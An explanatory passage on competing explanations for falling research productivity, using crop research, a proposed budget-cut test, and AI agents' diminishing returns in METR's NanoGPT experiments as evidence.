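Most of the explanations predict a falling ratio of progress to effort, so measuring that ratio is not enough to tell them apart. They differ in what they predict would happen if research effort stopped growing.

| Explanation | If research effort stopped growing | Distinctive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion of a fixed pool | Research productivity keeps falling as the technology improves | Heavily searched problems gain least from cheap extra attempts |
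| Burden of knowledge | Keeps falling as knowledge grows | Training and teams grow, but much less in new fields |
| Duplication | Stops falling at once | Productivity rises when funders cut effort |
| Weaker recruits | Stops falling when research's share of the workforce levels off | New researchers score lower on the same tests |
| Interdependent parts | Keeps falling | Progress speeds up after engineers separate the parts |
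| Physical ceiling | Progress ends at the same level, only later | Physicists can calculate the limit in advance |
| Defensive research and weak markets | Depends on competition | Technical measures improve while sales and productivity lag |

Crops come closest to this experiment. Clancy found that cotton and wheat yields grew steadily through long periods when research effort was roughly constant. If depletion were as strong as the average β of 4.5 for seed research implies, 20 years of constant effort should have cut a yield growth rate of 1.5 percent by more than half. Steady growth is easier to explain if part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from duplicated work or less able recruits. But farm research can take decades to reach the field, so earlier growth in research may have sustained the growth in yields.

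A sudden change in research effort would show more clearly how much crowding contributes to diminishing returns, as long as the change was unrelated to the field's prospects. For example, a government might halve a research budget for purely fiscal reasons. If output then fell by much less than half within a few years, crowding had been a large part of the problem. Researchers would need to track output long enough to separate the effect of the cut from the results of work already under way.

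AI agents offer another test of why returns diminish. A company can copy a trained model with everything it knows, so extra agents need no schooling and are as able as the first. Agents still met diminishing returns in METR's NanoGPT experiments, and neither the burden of knowledge nor weaker recruits can explain that.

That result suggests that the agents used up only the ideas they could reach, since people went on improving the same program. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post that discusses Cunningham's work, concludes that a laboratory should spend on agents first and then on people, unless AI can do all of the research. If a better model found many new improvements in a program that earlier agents could no longer improve, the limit would have been the agents' ability more than the supply of ideas.
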